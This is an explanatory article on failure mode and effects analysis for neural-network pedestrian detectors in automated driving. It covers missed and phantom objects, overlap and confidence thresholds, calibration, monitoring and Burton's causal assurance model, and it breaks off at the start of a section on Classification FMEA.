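# Failure mode and effects analysis of missed and phantom objects in neural-network perception for automated driving

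## What FMEA is and how a neural detector makes errors

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for working out how a product could fail before it reaches its users. For each part of the product, a team of engineers lists in a table the ways it can fail, the causes and effects of each failure, and the measures that already guard against it. They then rate the risks to decide where to act first. According to *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a guide from the quality centre of the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA QMC), car industry standards require contracts between manufacturers and suppliers to include technical risk analyses, and FMEA is the fundamental method for them.

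Automated driving has added a new kind of part to these tables. An automated car has to locate the people and objects around it, and much of that work is done by neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical parameters. Training adjusts these parameters using labelled example images. An object detector is a neural network that finds pedestrians, cars and other objects in a camera image. It can miss a pedestrian (a false negative), report an object that is not there (a false positive, or phantom), or mislabel a real object. The car can then hit a pedestrian the detector missed, or brake hard for a phantom when the road ahead is clear and traffic is close behind.

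### One row of the table

The current reference text for automotive FMEA is a handbook that VDA and its North American counterpart, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), published together in 2019. Until then, suppliers who served both markets had to rate the same analysis against two different sets of tables. The handbook sets out seven steps. The team sets the boundaries of the analysis, breaks the product down into its elements, gives each element its functions, and then identifies how each function could go wrong. It then rates the risks, improves the design, and writes a report. A design FMEA applies these steps to a product, and a process FMEA applies them to the process of making it.

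The fourth step yields the failure modes. A function can be lost completely, weaken, work intermittently, work only in part, or act when it should not. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, the handbook assigns each failure mode to the element under study, its effect to the level above, and its cause to the level below.

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, carried out such an analysis on a vehicle's front colour camera. They divided the camera into five components: the lens, the body, the Bayer filter (a mosaic of colour filters over the sensor), the image sensor and the processor that turns raw sensor data into a picture. Their findings for a broken lens fill one row, shown here vertically.

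| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Lens of the front camera |
| Function | Collect light and reproduce the scene as an image |
| Failure mode | Broken or scratched lens |
| Cause | Jolts of the vehicle; gravel from the tyres of nearby vehicles |
| Effect | The camera still delivers images, with an added line or a more complicated pattern |
| Existing controls | Image processing may detect the damage, but can hardly restore a clean image |
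| Severity, occurrence, detection | No ratings |

The last line normally holds three numbers from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect is, and occurrence is how often the cause arises. A detection rating of 10 means that the controls are very unlikely to find the problem, though newcomers often read this scale the other way round. Ceccarelli and Secci gave no ratings because they had no reference data to base credible ones on. This difficulty is worse with neural networks.

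### Why multiplying the ratings misleads

Teams used to multiply the three ratings into a risk priority number and address the failure modes with the highest numbers first. In an invented example, a cracked lens hides a pedestrian from the braking system, and the team rates it 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection, which gives 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. Condensation makes the driver's parking image hazy, and the team rates it 4, 5 and 4, which gives 4 × 5 × 4 = 80. The team would address the haze first because its score is twice as high, even though the cracked lens can lead to a death.

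Multiplying the ratings is misleading because they are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily two and a half times as bad, and a good detection rating can offset a fatal severity. Multiplication also loses information. Of the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings, 21 give a product of exactly 80, and their severities run from 1 to 10. In slides that introduced the new handbook, AIAG and VDA (2019) used this same value to show that the product does not distinguish such combinations. Quality Digest (2020) compared a mode rated 10, 8 and 3 with one rated 3, 8 and 10, which both score 240. Controls catch nearly all cases of the first mode before shipment, but the few that escape can kill a customer. The second mode reaches many customers and annoys them slightly.

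According to the same article, older practice required attention for any mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever the product, so a careful team would not have ignored the cracked lens. But a ranking that must be overridden for lethal failures is poorly suited to safety work.

The 2019 handbook replaced the product with a lookup table. The table assigns each of the 1,000 combinations a high, medium or low action priority, giving the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. The handbook recommends that the team respond to a medium priority by either improving its controls or documenting why the existing ones are enough. Further action on a low priority is optional. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), the American FMEA standard, has since introduced the same method.

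A lookup table doesn't help a team without failure data, because the team still has to supply an occurrence rating. The handbook also added a chapter that matters for automated driving, on a supplementary analysis for monitoring and system response, or FMEA-MSR (AIAG, 2019). In a design FMEA, "detection" means finding the weakness during development, for example in a test on a proving ground. FMEA-MSR covers the vehicle in customer use. The team rates how often the failure arises and how well the vehicle monitors for it and responds, for example with a radar check that overrules the camera at 50 km/h.

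### Boxes, labels and scores

For each image, an object detector produces a list of supposed objects. Each entry has a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. To measure how often the list is wrong, evaluators run the detector on images with known correct boxes and labels and try to match each reported box to a real object.

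A detected box can be paired with a correct box only if the two have the same label and overlap enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the correct box around a pedestrian is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 30 pixels too far to the right. Each box covers 20,000 square pixels. They share 70 × 200 = 14,000 square pixels, and together they cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 14,000 = 26,000. The IoU is 14,000 / 26,000, or about 0.54.

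If the evaluator requires an IoU of at least 0.5, this is a true positive. At a threshold of 0.6, the same output counts as two errors: a false positive, because the detector's box matches nothing, and a false negative, because the pedestrian has no matching box. For two equal boxes of width *w*, shifted sideways by *d*, the IoU is (*w* − *d*) / (*w* + *d*), so a threshold of 0.5 allows a shift of up to one third of the width and a threshold of 0.6 allows up to one quarter. KITTI, a widely used set of street images from Karlsruhe, requires an overlap of 70% for cars. A figure for missed objects therefore means little without its overlap rule. A miss counted under such a rule also may not affect how the car drives, since a car that brakes for the shifted box would most likely have braked for a correctly placed one.

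Some other conventions affect the counts. If the detector draws two boxes around one pedestrian, evaluators normally accept the better one and count the other as a false positive. If it labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, separate counts for each class include a missed pedestrian and a phantom cyclist, though the detector made only one mistake. Evaluators don't count true negatives because there is no natural number of places in an image where the detector rightly reported nothing, so phantom rates are usually given per image, per hour or per kilometre.

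Engineers must choose a confidence threshold, and the vehicle acts only on boxes that score above it. This threshold determines whether missed or phantom objects are the more common error. In a hypothetical scene with four pedestrians, a detector reports six boxes. Four are on the pedestrians, with scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.55 and 0.20. The other two are on a signpost (0.70) and a reflection in a shop window (0.35).

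| Lowest score accepted | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of accepted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Lowering the cut enough to accept the faint pedestrian, who scores 0.20, also admits the signpost and the reflection. No cut removes both kinds of error in this scene, because the signpost scores higher than two of the people. Real detectors have the same problem. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) note in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* that modern networks tend to be overconfident and sometimes give false predictions high scores. A stricter cut does little to remove a phantom with a score of 0.95.

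Researchers often summarize the trade-off between precision and recall in one number, average precision. In KITTI's version, it is the mean of the precision at 40 evenly spaced levels of recall, where each level takes the best precision available at that recall or higher. Average precision is useful for comparing detectors, but less useful for an FMEA, because a drop can come from more misses or more phantoms, which lead to different hazards.

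Ceccarelli and Secci used this measure to partly make up for the ratings missing from their table. They altered street images to imitate 130 variants of the camera failures and tested how well six published detectors found cars in them. On clean images, the four detectors that work from a single camera had an average precision between 86% and 89%. Under five simulated patterns of raindrops, the mean fell to between 67% and 74%, and the worst pattern brought one detector down to 21%. Broken lenses did less harm on average (82% to 87%), although the worst scratches lowered the same detector's score by almost 28 points. These figures give some indication of how bad each failure can be, but they don't measure how often it occurs, because the researchers chose the overlays rather than sampling them from real traffic.

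The surprising results came from failures that look mild to a person. At a medium level of blur the cars were still recognisable by eye, yet no detector got above 60%. When the researchers rescaled the colour channels to imitate a failed Bayer filter, the average precision of all four single-camera detectors dropped below 10%, while one of the two stereo detectors lost only 3% on its 2D boxes. An engineer who knows the camera can fill in the camera's row in the FMEA table as far as the altered image, but the effect on detection depends on the network, and inspecting the image does not reveal it.

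### From fault to hazard

The best-known vocabulary for such chains predates the use of neural networks in cars. Avizienis and colleagues set it out for computer systems in 2004. The chain starts with a fault, such as a wrong line of code, which can lie dormant for years. When some input activates the fault, it produces an error, which is an incorrect part of the system's internal state. If the error reaches the output, the system fails, meaning that the service it delivers departs from the correct one. A component's failure then acts as a fault in the larger system. The FMEA handbook links causes, modes and effects across levels in the same way.

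Sämann and colleagues trace perception errors to an insufficiency, a systematic, latent weakness of the network such as poor generalisation to unfamiliar data or poor robustness to dirt on the lens. Certain inputs trigger the insufficiency and cause an error: a false positive, a false negative, a wrong size or position, an unreliable confidence score, or a late answer. They reserve the word "failure" for the vehicle as a whole, for example when it brakes unnecessarily. Many errors do not lead to such a failure. Ceccarelli and Secci fed images with camera failures to a self-driving program in a simulator. In the extreme case of a completely black image, some runs on a straight road still succeeded because the car kept driving and nothing was in its path.

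ISO 21448 has its own chain. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) applies it to neural networks. One of the paper's examples is a stop sign with a design that is new to the network.

- The cause is that the training data held no similar signs.
- The insufficiency is the network's inability to generalise to them.
- The triggering condition is the appearance of such a sign at the roadside.
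- The error, in the standard's language an "output insufficiency", is that the network does not recognise the sign correctly.
- The hazard is that the vehicle does not stop.

If the network mistakes a new stop sign for a different sign that also orders a stop, the error creates no hazard. Abrecht and colleagues also warn against tackling errors directly. A missed stop sign may result from an unfamiliar design or from a sticker made to fool the network, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. An FMEA therefore needs a separate row for each cause of a failure mode.

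ISO 21448 exists because an older standard, ISO 26262, leaves these cases out. ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctions such as a memory error, a dead sensor or a bug in the brake software. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, by exposure to the situation and by how well people could control it. These ratings determine an integrity level, which sets how strict the development must be. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), where every component works as designed but the vehicle is still unsafe because its perception or decision logic was inadequate for the situation.

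Ceccarelli and Secci's table of camera failures includes both malfunctions and what ISO 21448 calls triggering conditions. A cracked lens is a malfunction. Raindrops on an undamaged lens are a triggering condition, and they expose a weakness in the network rather than the camera.

### Why a trained network fits the table badly

An engineer can fill in the row for a lens because people know how glass fails. But a neural network consists of layers of parameters, and no single parameter has a job like "recognise legs" that could go into the function column, let alone a catalogue of known ways to fail at it. Sämann and colleagues count it as an insufficiency in itself that nobody can rigorously explain which features of an image led to a given output. The function of the whole network, such as "detect every pedestrian", is also hard to define. Abrecht and colleagues argue that no one can fully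 specify the operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions in which the system has to work) down to details such as clothing, light and texture.

A network also makes errors when nothing is broken. Replacing it with an identical copy does not help, because the copy has the same weakness, as does every other car with the same software. The occurrence rating, which reflects wear and damage for a lens, would have to reflect how often a car encounters scenes that trigger the network's weakness, and the engineers may not know which scenes those are.

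Carmakers still analyse software risks mostly with methods designed for hardware, according to *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a volume of recommendations from the German automotive industry association VDA whose scope includes AI models. VDA attributes "methodological limitations" in particular to the latest version of FMEA, the industry's standard method. It adds that the rules of the International Automotive Task Force, which sets quality requirements for suppliers, restrict flexibility further. It finds existing risk analyses often "too time-consuming, too labor-intensive and not effective enough", and warns that they can overlook risks because the team failed to identify an operating condition or an interface. An FMEA covers only the states that the team knew about and wrote down. VDA considers that limit especially serious for software, where unspecified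 behaviour can emerge.

In the same volume, an annex still rates FMEA "suitable" for software-based functions, and the model procedure for safety-related systems begins with a design FMEA of the whole system. The volume treats insufficient training data under ISO 21448, but states that this standard offers no quantitative risk assessment or specific countermeasures, and refers readers back to FMEA for help with the measures. This position may change. VDA took comments on the text until 21 January 2026, and VDA QMC's *Project groups status* (2026) then forecast a final version for the first quarter. By June, VDA QMC listed the project as awaiting an application in the third quarter, with the group due to finish at the end of 2027.

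VDA advises teams that use FMEA on software in the meantime to analyse functions and the logical ways they can fail, rather than individual lines of code. This approach suits a detector better than its inner workings would suggest. The detector's function is to report the objects in front of the car, and it can report them wrongly in only a few ways, even though the scenes that cause errors are too numerous to list.

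## An FMEA table for a pedestrian detector

An FMEA table for a detector can start from these few kinds of wrong output. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes how engineers can trace them back to their causes and forward to the behaviour of the car. The paper is about safety assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a pedestrian detector, the argument has to cover the errors that remain after training and how the rest of the car handles them.

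### From training data to vehicle behaviour

Burton's causal model uses the same chain from cause to insufficiency to error, and adds a post-processing stage between the error and the hazard. In this stage, software checks, filters or corrects the network's output before the car acts on it.

Burton distinguishes the model (the trained network alone) from the machine-learning system, which also includes the post-processing. A missed pedestrian is a model error. It becomes a safety-related failure only if the post-processing doesn't compensate for it and the car could then behave unsafely.

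Suppose a detector's training images contain almost nobody carrying an open umbrella, and the network has learned to rely on heads and shoulders. A woman crosses the road with her umbrella hiding both, and the network fails to detect her. If the car also has radar, its software may detect something moving across the lane where the camera found no object, and slow the car. Without that check, the car drives on towards her.

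Engineers can break this chain at the cause or the insufficiency with a design-time measure, such as adding pictures of people with umbrellas, or at the error with an operation-time measure, such as the radar check. Burton bases the layout loosely on a bow-tie diagram, in which causes on the left converge on an unwanted event and consequences spread out to the right, with barriers on both sides.

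The analysis also has to record what Burton calls exacerbating factors, which could weaken each barrier. For example, collecting more data is a weak remedy if the relevant scenes are too rare to film enough of them. Nobody can fully explain a network's results, which also makes it harder to find the cause of an error and to design a check for it.

Burton leaves malfunctions of the computer and its software to ISO 26262 and similar standards.

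Burton's text treats the network's insufficiencies as the failure modes of a classic FMEA. Starting from error classes is easier in practice, because evaluators can count missed pedestrians on a test set before they know why the network missed them. The team then has to support its hypothesis about which insufficiency caused the misses.

### What the detector has to guarantee

A team must state what the detector should do before it can decide what counts as an error. Burton argues that "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague. Engineers must settle who counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how hidden a pedestrian can be before the detector is no longer required to find them, and how many wrong results in a row the car can receive without doing something unsafe.

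Burton uses a safety contract for this purpose. The contract has assumptions about the input and guarantees about the output. An invented contract for a city car might assume a clean camera lens, daylight, and a pedestrian 5 to 40 metres ahead who is at most half hidden. It might guarantee a box labelled "pedestrian" that overlaps the correct box with an IoU of at least 0.5. In symbols, the contract reads:

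∀ *i* ∈ *I*: *A*(*i*) ⇒ *G*(*i*, *M*(*i*))

Here *I* is the set of all inputs, *A* the assumptions, *M*(*i*) the system's output for input *i*, and *G* the guarantees. For every input that meets the assumptions, the output must meet the guarantees. The guarantees can also limit the error rate, require errors to be spread evenly over different kinds of input, or require stable results when the light changes slightly.

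No one can prove this for every street scene, so ISO 21448 asks for a quantitative acceptance criterion instead. Burton writes it as a minimum probability, *AC*:

P(*G* holds, given that *A* holds) ≥ *AC*

The probability refers to the mix of scenes the car will actually meet. Nobody knows that mix exactly. Engineers therefore use a measured failure rate, λ:

λ = (tested inputs where *A* holds and *G* fails) / (tested inputs where *A* holds)

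The system passes if 1 − λ is greater than *AC*. The calculation counts every tested input equally, so the choice of test images can determine whether the system passes.

For example, suppose a contract covers both day and night. The detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night, and 5% of real encounters happen at night. Its true miss rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%. If only 1% of the test encounters are at night, the measured rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 10% = 1.09%. With an acceptance criterion of 0.988, which allows a miss rate of up to 1.2%, the detector passes the test even though its true miss rate is above the limit. A test set split evenly between day and night would give 5.5%, which overstates the average miss rate but exposes the weakness at night much better.

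Burton recommends test inputs that reflect the expected conditions of use, but also wants tests that are good at finding failures, which calls for a different sample. A team can do both by testing many night scenes, reporting the failure rate for those scenes separately, and then weighting the results by how often the car will drive at night.

A stricter criterion also requires more tests. If a detector finds every pedestrian in *n* independent encounters, testers can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, and a rate below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. Multiple frames of the same pedestrian crossing the road do not count as independent encounters.

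Choosing the *AC* is a different problem. Under the ISO/TR 4804 guidelines, an automated car should be demonstrably safer than an average human driver. This requirement applies to the whole car, so engineers have to translate it into a number for the detector. One possible measure is the remaining accuracy rate, the share of inputs on which the network is both confident (say, above 0.7) and correct. A team might require 95%, with the residual errors spread evenly over all scenarios. This target makes sense only if other parts of the car handle most of the remaining 5%.

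### Filling in the rows

The third version of Burton's paper includes an example table. Each row has an error class, an insufficiency and a cause, followed by design-time and operation-time measures with a metric for each. The illustrative rows below use the same columns for a pedestrian detector and combine measures from Burton's text with standard techniques.

| Error class | Insufficiency | Cause | Design-time measure; metric | Operation-time measure; metric |
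|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative | Poor generalisation to less common pedestrians, such as wheelchair users | Underspecification; too few examples in the training data | Define who counts as a pedestrian and add images; recall for each group | Search radar data for objects the camera missed; share of misses caught |
| False positive | Reliance on a spurious correlation, such as crossing stripes | Nearly every crossing in the training images has a pedestrian on it | Add images of empty crossings; phantoms per image | Check whether the object moves plausibly; share of phantoms caught |
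| False negative or false positive | Poor performance in unfamiliar conditions | Distributional shift | Add data from the new conditions; precision and recall for each condition | Out-of-distribution detection; share of unfamiliar images flagged |
| Unreliable confidence score | Overconfidence | Training keeps rewarding higher scores on examples the network already gets right | Temperature scaling; calibration error | Estimate uncertainty for each result; share of errors flagged as uncertain |
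| False negative or false positive | Poor robustness to small image changes | Training images contain too few such changes | Adversarial training; size of the change tolerated | Compare with a detector that uses another sensor; share of errors caught |

In the wheelchair row, underspecification means that the requirements and training data do not determine the correct behaviour. Training data largely replace a written specification, so training does not resolve a question that nobody settled during labelling. If some labellers mark a wheelchair user as a pedestrian and others do not, the network is trained on contradictory labels. If the data contain no wheelchair users, two networks with identical test scores can treat them differently on the road. Adding images helps only after someone has decided how wheelchair users should be labelled.

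Burton also names scalable oversight as a cause of insufficiencies, meaning the difficulty of supervising a system when people cannot check everything it does. A fleet of test cars records far more video than people can label, so a developer might have an older network label most of it. If the older network misses distant pedestrians, the labels omit them, and training then penalises the new network for detecting them. An overall score against the same faulty labels would hide the problem. A useful metric is the share of labels that are wrong when people recheck a random sample.

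A spurious correlation, listed in the crossing row, is a pattern that helps the network during training but is unrelated to the object itself. For example, *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) recounts that about a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, a public collection of labelled photographs, carry a watermark in the lower left corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues showed that a classifier had learned to recognise the watermark and failed when they removed it. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its master's reactions.

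Engineers can look for such shortcuts using heat maps that mark the parts of an image that most influence the network's decision. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) combines heat maps with numerical scores to pick out suspicious examples from large image collections, and includes false positives that arose from shortcuts. The experiments were on image classification, where the network labels a whole picture. They show that shortcuts can cause false positives, but not how often they make a car's detector report phantom pedestrians.

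A network that associates pedestrians with crossing stripes could also miss a person on a road without stripes, so the same insufficiency also belongs in a false-negative row. That row would need a different operation-time measure, because checking the movement of a reported object doesn't help detect a person the network never reported. The movement check may also fail to catch some phantoms, because a phantom that stays in one place on a crossing looks much like a pedestrian waiting there.

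Researchers describe this insufficiency under several names, so a team searching for remedies may find only some of them. Delzer and Bender (2026) list shortcut learning, simplicity bias, the Clever Hans effect, invariant risk minimization and distributionally robust optimization among the frameworks that address failures from spurious correlations. Some of these terms describe the problem and others describe a training method. An FMEA entry is easier to test if it states the learned pattern in plain words, such as "stripes taken as a sign of a pedestrian", than if it uses one of these terms.

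Distributional shift means that the inputs on the road differ from those in training. A developer might train a network in summer and release it in winter, when people wear bulky coats and snow covers the kerbs. The world can also change after release, as when electric scooters become common. Burton treats distributional shift as a cause, and the network's poor performance on the new inputs as the insufficiency. This distinction affects the choice of remedy because engineers cannot prevent changes in weather, clothing or vehicles, but they can retrain the network or restrict where the car drives.

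Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise unfamiliar inputs during driving. Statistical methods compare the image, or the activity it produces inside the network, with what was typical of the training data. Simpler checks can also help, such as using a map to detect that the car has left the area it was designed for, or a rain sensor to detect weather it was not designed for. But the network can miss a pedestrian in an image that these methods classify as familiar, so the share of unfamiliar images they flag does not measure how many missed pedestrians they catch.

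### Confidence scores and small disturbances

Temperature scaling, in the overconfidence row, corrects confidence scores without retraining the network. The score should match the chance of being right, so in Burton's example, about 80% of detections with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) describe two main ways to do this. One is to train the detector from scratch with a different objective, and the other is to adjust the scores of a finished detector, as temperature scaling does.

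Suppose a network converts an internal value *z* into a confidence of 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). Temperature scaling divides *z* by a single number *T*, which engineers choose so that the scores fit a set of labelled images. With *T* = 2, the confidence of a detection with *z* = 2.94 falls from 0.95 to 0.81, and that of a weaker detection with *z* = 1.39 falls from 0.80 to 0.67.

Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the two detections, so a pedestrian who scores below a signpost will still score below it. The scaling helps the software that combines camera and radar, which can then give a doubtful camera result less weight. It doesn't help when the network produced no box for the pedestrian.

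The usual calibration metric is the detection expected calibration error. Evaluators group the boxes by confidence, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct boxes in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a group has 200 boxes with an average confidence of 0.90 and 150 are correct, its gap is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. A detector can have well-calibrated scores and still miss many people. Kuzucu and colleagues note that researchers typically report the calibration error together with average precision.

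Another way to handle doubtful results is to estimate uncertainty for each image. One common method runs the network several times on the same image, switching off a different random selection of its units each time. If a box appears in every run, the result is fairly stable. If it appears in only half of them, the car can treat it with caution. The repeated runs take computing time, which matters in a moving car, and a network can still give the same wrong result in every run.

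Adversarial training, in the last row, addresses small image changes that a person would barely notice but that make the network miss a pedestrian. A search algorithm looks for such a change, and engineers add the altered image to the training data with the correct label, then repeat the process. The network becomes harder to fool with changes of that kind but may gain little protection against others.

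A robustness certificate is stronger than a failed search for such changes because it proves mathematically that no change up to a certain size can alter the network's output on a given image. Burton describes the lower and upper bounds that researchers use for the smallest change that fools the network. No change smaller than the lower bound can fool it. Researchers usually obtain the upper bound by finding a change that does. If a certificate covers changes of up to 2 brightness levels per pixel, and an attack succeeds with 6, the true limit lies between 2 and 6.

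The proof covers only that image and that type of change, not fog, a fallen pedestrian or a cracked lens, all of which alter the image by far more than a few brightness levels. A team that enters "certified radius" as its metric still has to show that a larger radius leads to fewer missed pedestrians on the road.

### Combining the evidence

Burton sorts the evidence for an assurance case into four categories. Engineers can measure the failure rate directly, examine particular insufficiencies, evaluate how well operation-time measures work, or show that design-time measures have improved the network. Burton argues that none of these would normally be enough alone. Direct measurement needs too many tests when the permitted failure rate is low, and a robustness test covers only one of the ways the network can fail.

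To connect them, Burton gives each measured property *k* a validation target, *VT*. Engineers take a set of test inputs *S* that meet the contract's assumptions and apply an evidence function *E*, which could be recall on wheelchair users or the average certified radius. The result has to reach the target:

*E*ₖ(*S*ₖ, *M*) ≥ *VT*ₖ

Operation-time measures get a target of their own. *OT*ₖ is the share of errors or insufficiencies of class *k* that these measures detect, and *DC*ₖ is the diagnostic coverage the system needs:

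*OT*ₖ(*S*ₖ, *M*) ≥ *DC*ₖ

If every property meets both targets, the team infers that the whole system meets its acceptance criterion. Burton marks this step with a special arrow because it is an inductive inference, not a proof, and calls the gap between the evidence and the conclusion a "leap of faith". The aim is to choose evidence that keeps this gap as small as possible.

The formulas do not show how to combine the individual results into an overall failure rate. This is fairly simple for missed pedestrians, because the team can multiply the number of misses by the share that the monitors fail to catch. No comparable calculation exists for a calibration error of 0.05 or a certified radius of 2 brightness levels. Those figures support the argument only if the team can show that such measurements predict dangerous errors. Burton asks for this kind of evidence and criticises work that improves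 individual metrics without making clear whether it leads to an acceptable level of safety.

If the argument is still too weak, the team changes the design and repeats the cycle. It can collect different training data, choose another network architecture or add a sensor. It can also reduce the demands on the detector, for example by making the car drive more slowly in heavy rain. Burton expects that some applications will never have a convincing argument without limits on where, or how often, the system is available.

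### Trading missed pedestrians for phantoms

The confidence threshold shows how design-time and operation-time measures interact. In an invented example, a detector misses 20 pedestrians and reports 200 phantoms per 1,000 pedestrian encounters. The car's monitors catch half of the misses and 99% of the phantoms. The engineers then lower the threshold, which reduces misses to 8 but raises phantoms to 600.

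| Threshold | Misses by the network | Misses left after monitoring | Phantoms from the network | Phantoms left after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 10 | 200 | 2 |
| Lower | 8 | 4 | 600 | 6 |

The network now makes 608 errors instead of 220, but the car is left with 10 instead of 12, with six fewer missed pedestrians and four more phantoms. Burton argues more generally that it can be better to accept some sporadic phantoms in return for fewer misses, because phantoms may be easier to detect in post-processing and misses may be more dangerous.

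The limits for each error determine whether the trade is acceptable. Suppose the car may have at most 5 uncaught errors of each kind per 1,000 encounters. The original threshold fails on misses, with 10, and the lower threshold fails on phantoms, with 6. To meet both limits at the lower threshold, the monitors would need to catch at least 37.5% of the misses and about 99.2% of the phantoms. At the original threshold, they would need to catch 75% and 97.5%. Lowering the threshold therefore relaxes the requirement on the monitor that looks for missed pedestrians and tightens it on the one that removes phantoms.

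The calculation assumes that the monitors catch the same share of errors at both thresholds, which may be wrong. The lower threshold recovers 12 of the original 20 misses. If those 12 include all 10 that the monitors were already catching, the monitors catch none of the remaining 8, and uncaught misses fall only from 10 to 8. If the 12 instead include all 10 that the monitors did not catch, the monitors catch all of the remaining 8. The number of uncaught misses could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 8, and the figure of 4 is the midpoint of that range.

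The same applies to phantoms. The lower threshold adds 400 new phantoms to the original 200, of which 2 were uncaught. If the monitors catch only 95% of the new ones, they miss 20, and the number of uncaught phantoms rises to 22. The team has to measure coverage again at the new threshold.

Diagnostic coverage also does not measure the harm a monitor can do. A check that removes phantoms may also remove a real pedestrian. At the lower threshold, the network finds 992 of the 1,000 pedestrians. If the check wrongly rejects 1% of those, it creates about 10 new misses, more than the 6 that the threshold change prevented. A useful row would list the monitor's false alarms as well as its coverage.

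Counting phantoms per 1,000 pedestrian encounters can also be misleading, because phantoms can occur on empty roads, where there are no encounters to count. A detector with a low rate could still cause frequent hard braking on a quiet motorway.

### What the rows leave out

Burton's table has no severity or occurrence ratings. It can help a team find causes and choose measures, but the team can't use it by itself to decide which row to address first. Severity varies within an error class. Missing a person on the pavement behind a fence is usually harmless, while missing the same person in the lane ahead may be fatal. Occurrence depends on the mix of scenes, as in the day-and-night example.

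The operation-time column is weakest for missed pedestrians. Software can check the size and movement of a phantom's box and whether it matches other sensors, but a missed pedestrian has no box to check. A monitor therefore has to search the whole scene for someone the network failed to report, which Burton says may need other algorithms and inputs, such as radar. An entry such as "compare with radar" lists a possible measure without showing that it is effective. Its coverage depends on whether radar detects the people the camera misses.

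A table with only misses and phantoms also leaves out the error classes of badly placed boxes and late answers, which are on Sämann and colleagues' list. A box that leaves out a pedestrian's legs could make the car misjudge the distance, even though the detector found the person.

Engineers can look for such gaps systematically with guidewords. These come from hazard and operability studies, which originated in the chemical industry, and prompt engineers to consider how a function could deviate from its intended behaviour. For a detector, "no" suggests a missed pedestrian, "more" a phantom or a duplicate box, "part of" a box around only the upper body, and "other than" a wrong label. "Late" suggests a correct box that arrives too slowly. At 50 km/h, a delay of 0.3 seconds means the car travels another 4 metres before it can react. A detector with this delay could still score perfectly on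 a set of still images.

The list of insufficiencies is harder to complete, because no similar set of prompts covers everything a network might have learned wrongly. Burton's list includes poor robustness, uneven performance across kinds of input and unreliable confidence. Burton treats the lack of explainability as a factor that weakens other measures, while Sämann and colleagues count it as an insufficiency. Burton's treatment fits the chain better, because a lack of explainability doesn't cause a network to miss a pedestrian, though it may lead engineers to repair the wrong thing afterward.

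Burton proposed that two standards then in preparation, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 5469, should refer to a causal model of this kind and to conditions for effective safety arguments. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, in 2024, but Burton's proposal is not evidence that the committee adopted these recommendations.

Even a complete table would contain numbers that the team cannot fully trust. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, look for remaining uncertainty in both the evidence and the structure of the argument. Related slides, *Uncertainty in ML safety assurance* (2023), use the term "assurance uncertainty" for a lack of confidence in the argument itself.

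The monitor that catches 99% of phantoms illustrates both kinds. Suppose the engineers got that figure from a test in which it caught 198 of 200 phantoms. A standard 95% confidence interval for its true coverage runs from about 96.4% to 99.9%. With 600 phantoms per 1,000 encounters, between 1 and 21 could then be left, instead of the 6 in the table. Testing the monitor on more phantoms would narrow this range. But if all the tested phantoms came from the original threshold, the result would still not justify using the 99% figure at a lower threshold, because that would assume the old and new phantoms are equally easy to catch.

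## Ranking misclassifications by their consequences

The harm from a misclassification depends on which wrong label the network assigns. If it labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, its output still contains a person to avoid, but if it labels the pedestrian as road surface, nothing in its output would make the car slow down.

Evaluators record these mistakes in a confusion matrix, which has one row for each true class and one column for each reported class. Diagonal cells count correct answers, and every other cell counts one type of error. The invented example below shows the pedestrian row for two networks, each tested on 1,000 pedestrians.

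| Network | Read as pedestrian | Read as cyclist | Read as background | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 45 | 5 | 545 |
| B | 950 | 5 | 45 | 4,505 |

Both networks recognise 95% of the pedestrians. The last column assigns 1 penalty point to a pedestrian classified as a cyclist and 100 to a pedestrian classified as background, which makes B's total penalty about eight times A's. The engineers need some way to justify the factor of 100, because it does not come from the matrix.

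### Classification FMEA

In *A safety analysis method for perceptual components in automated driving* (2019), Salay, Angus and Czarnecki proposed Classification FMEA (C-FMEA), a method for ranking misclassifications by their consequences. It treats each confusion of one class with another as a failure mode. The survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes C-FMEA as a way to identify failure modes and risk levels in perception models. Czarnecki's lecture slides, *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, present it as part of a proposed family of FMEAs for perception, which also includes methods for object detection and for networks that estimate a quantity.

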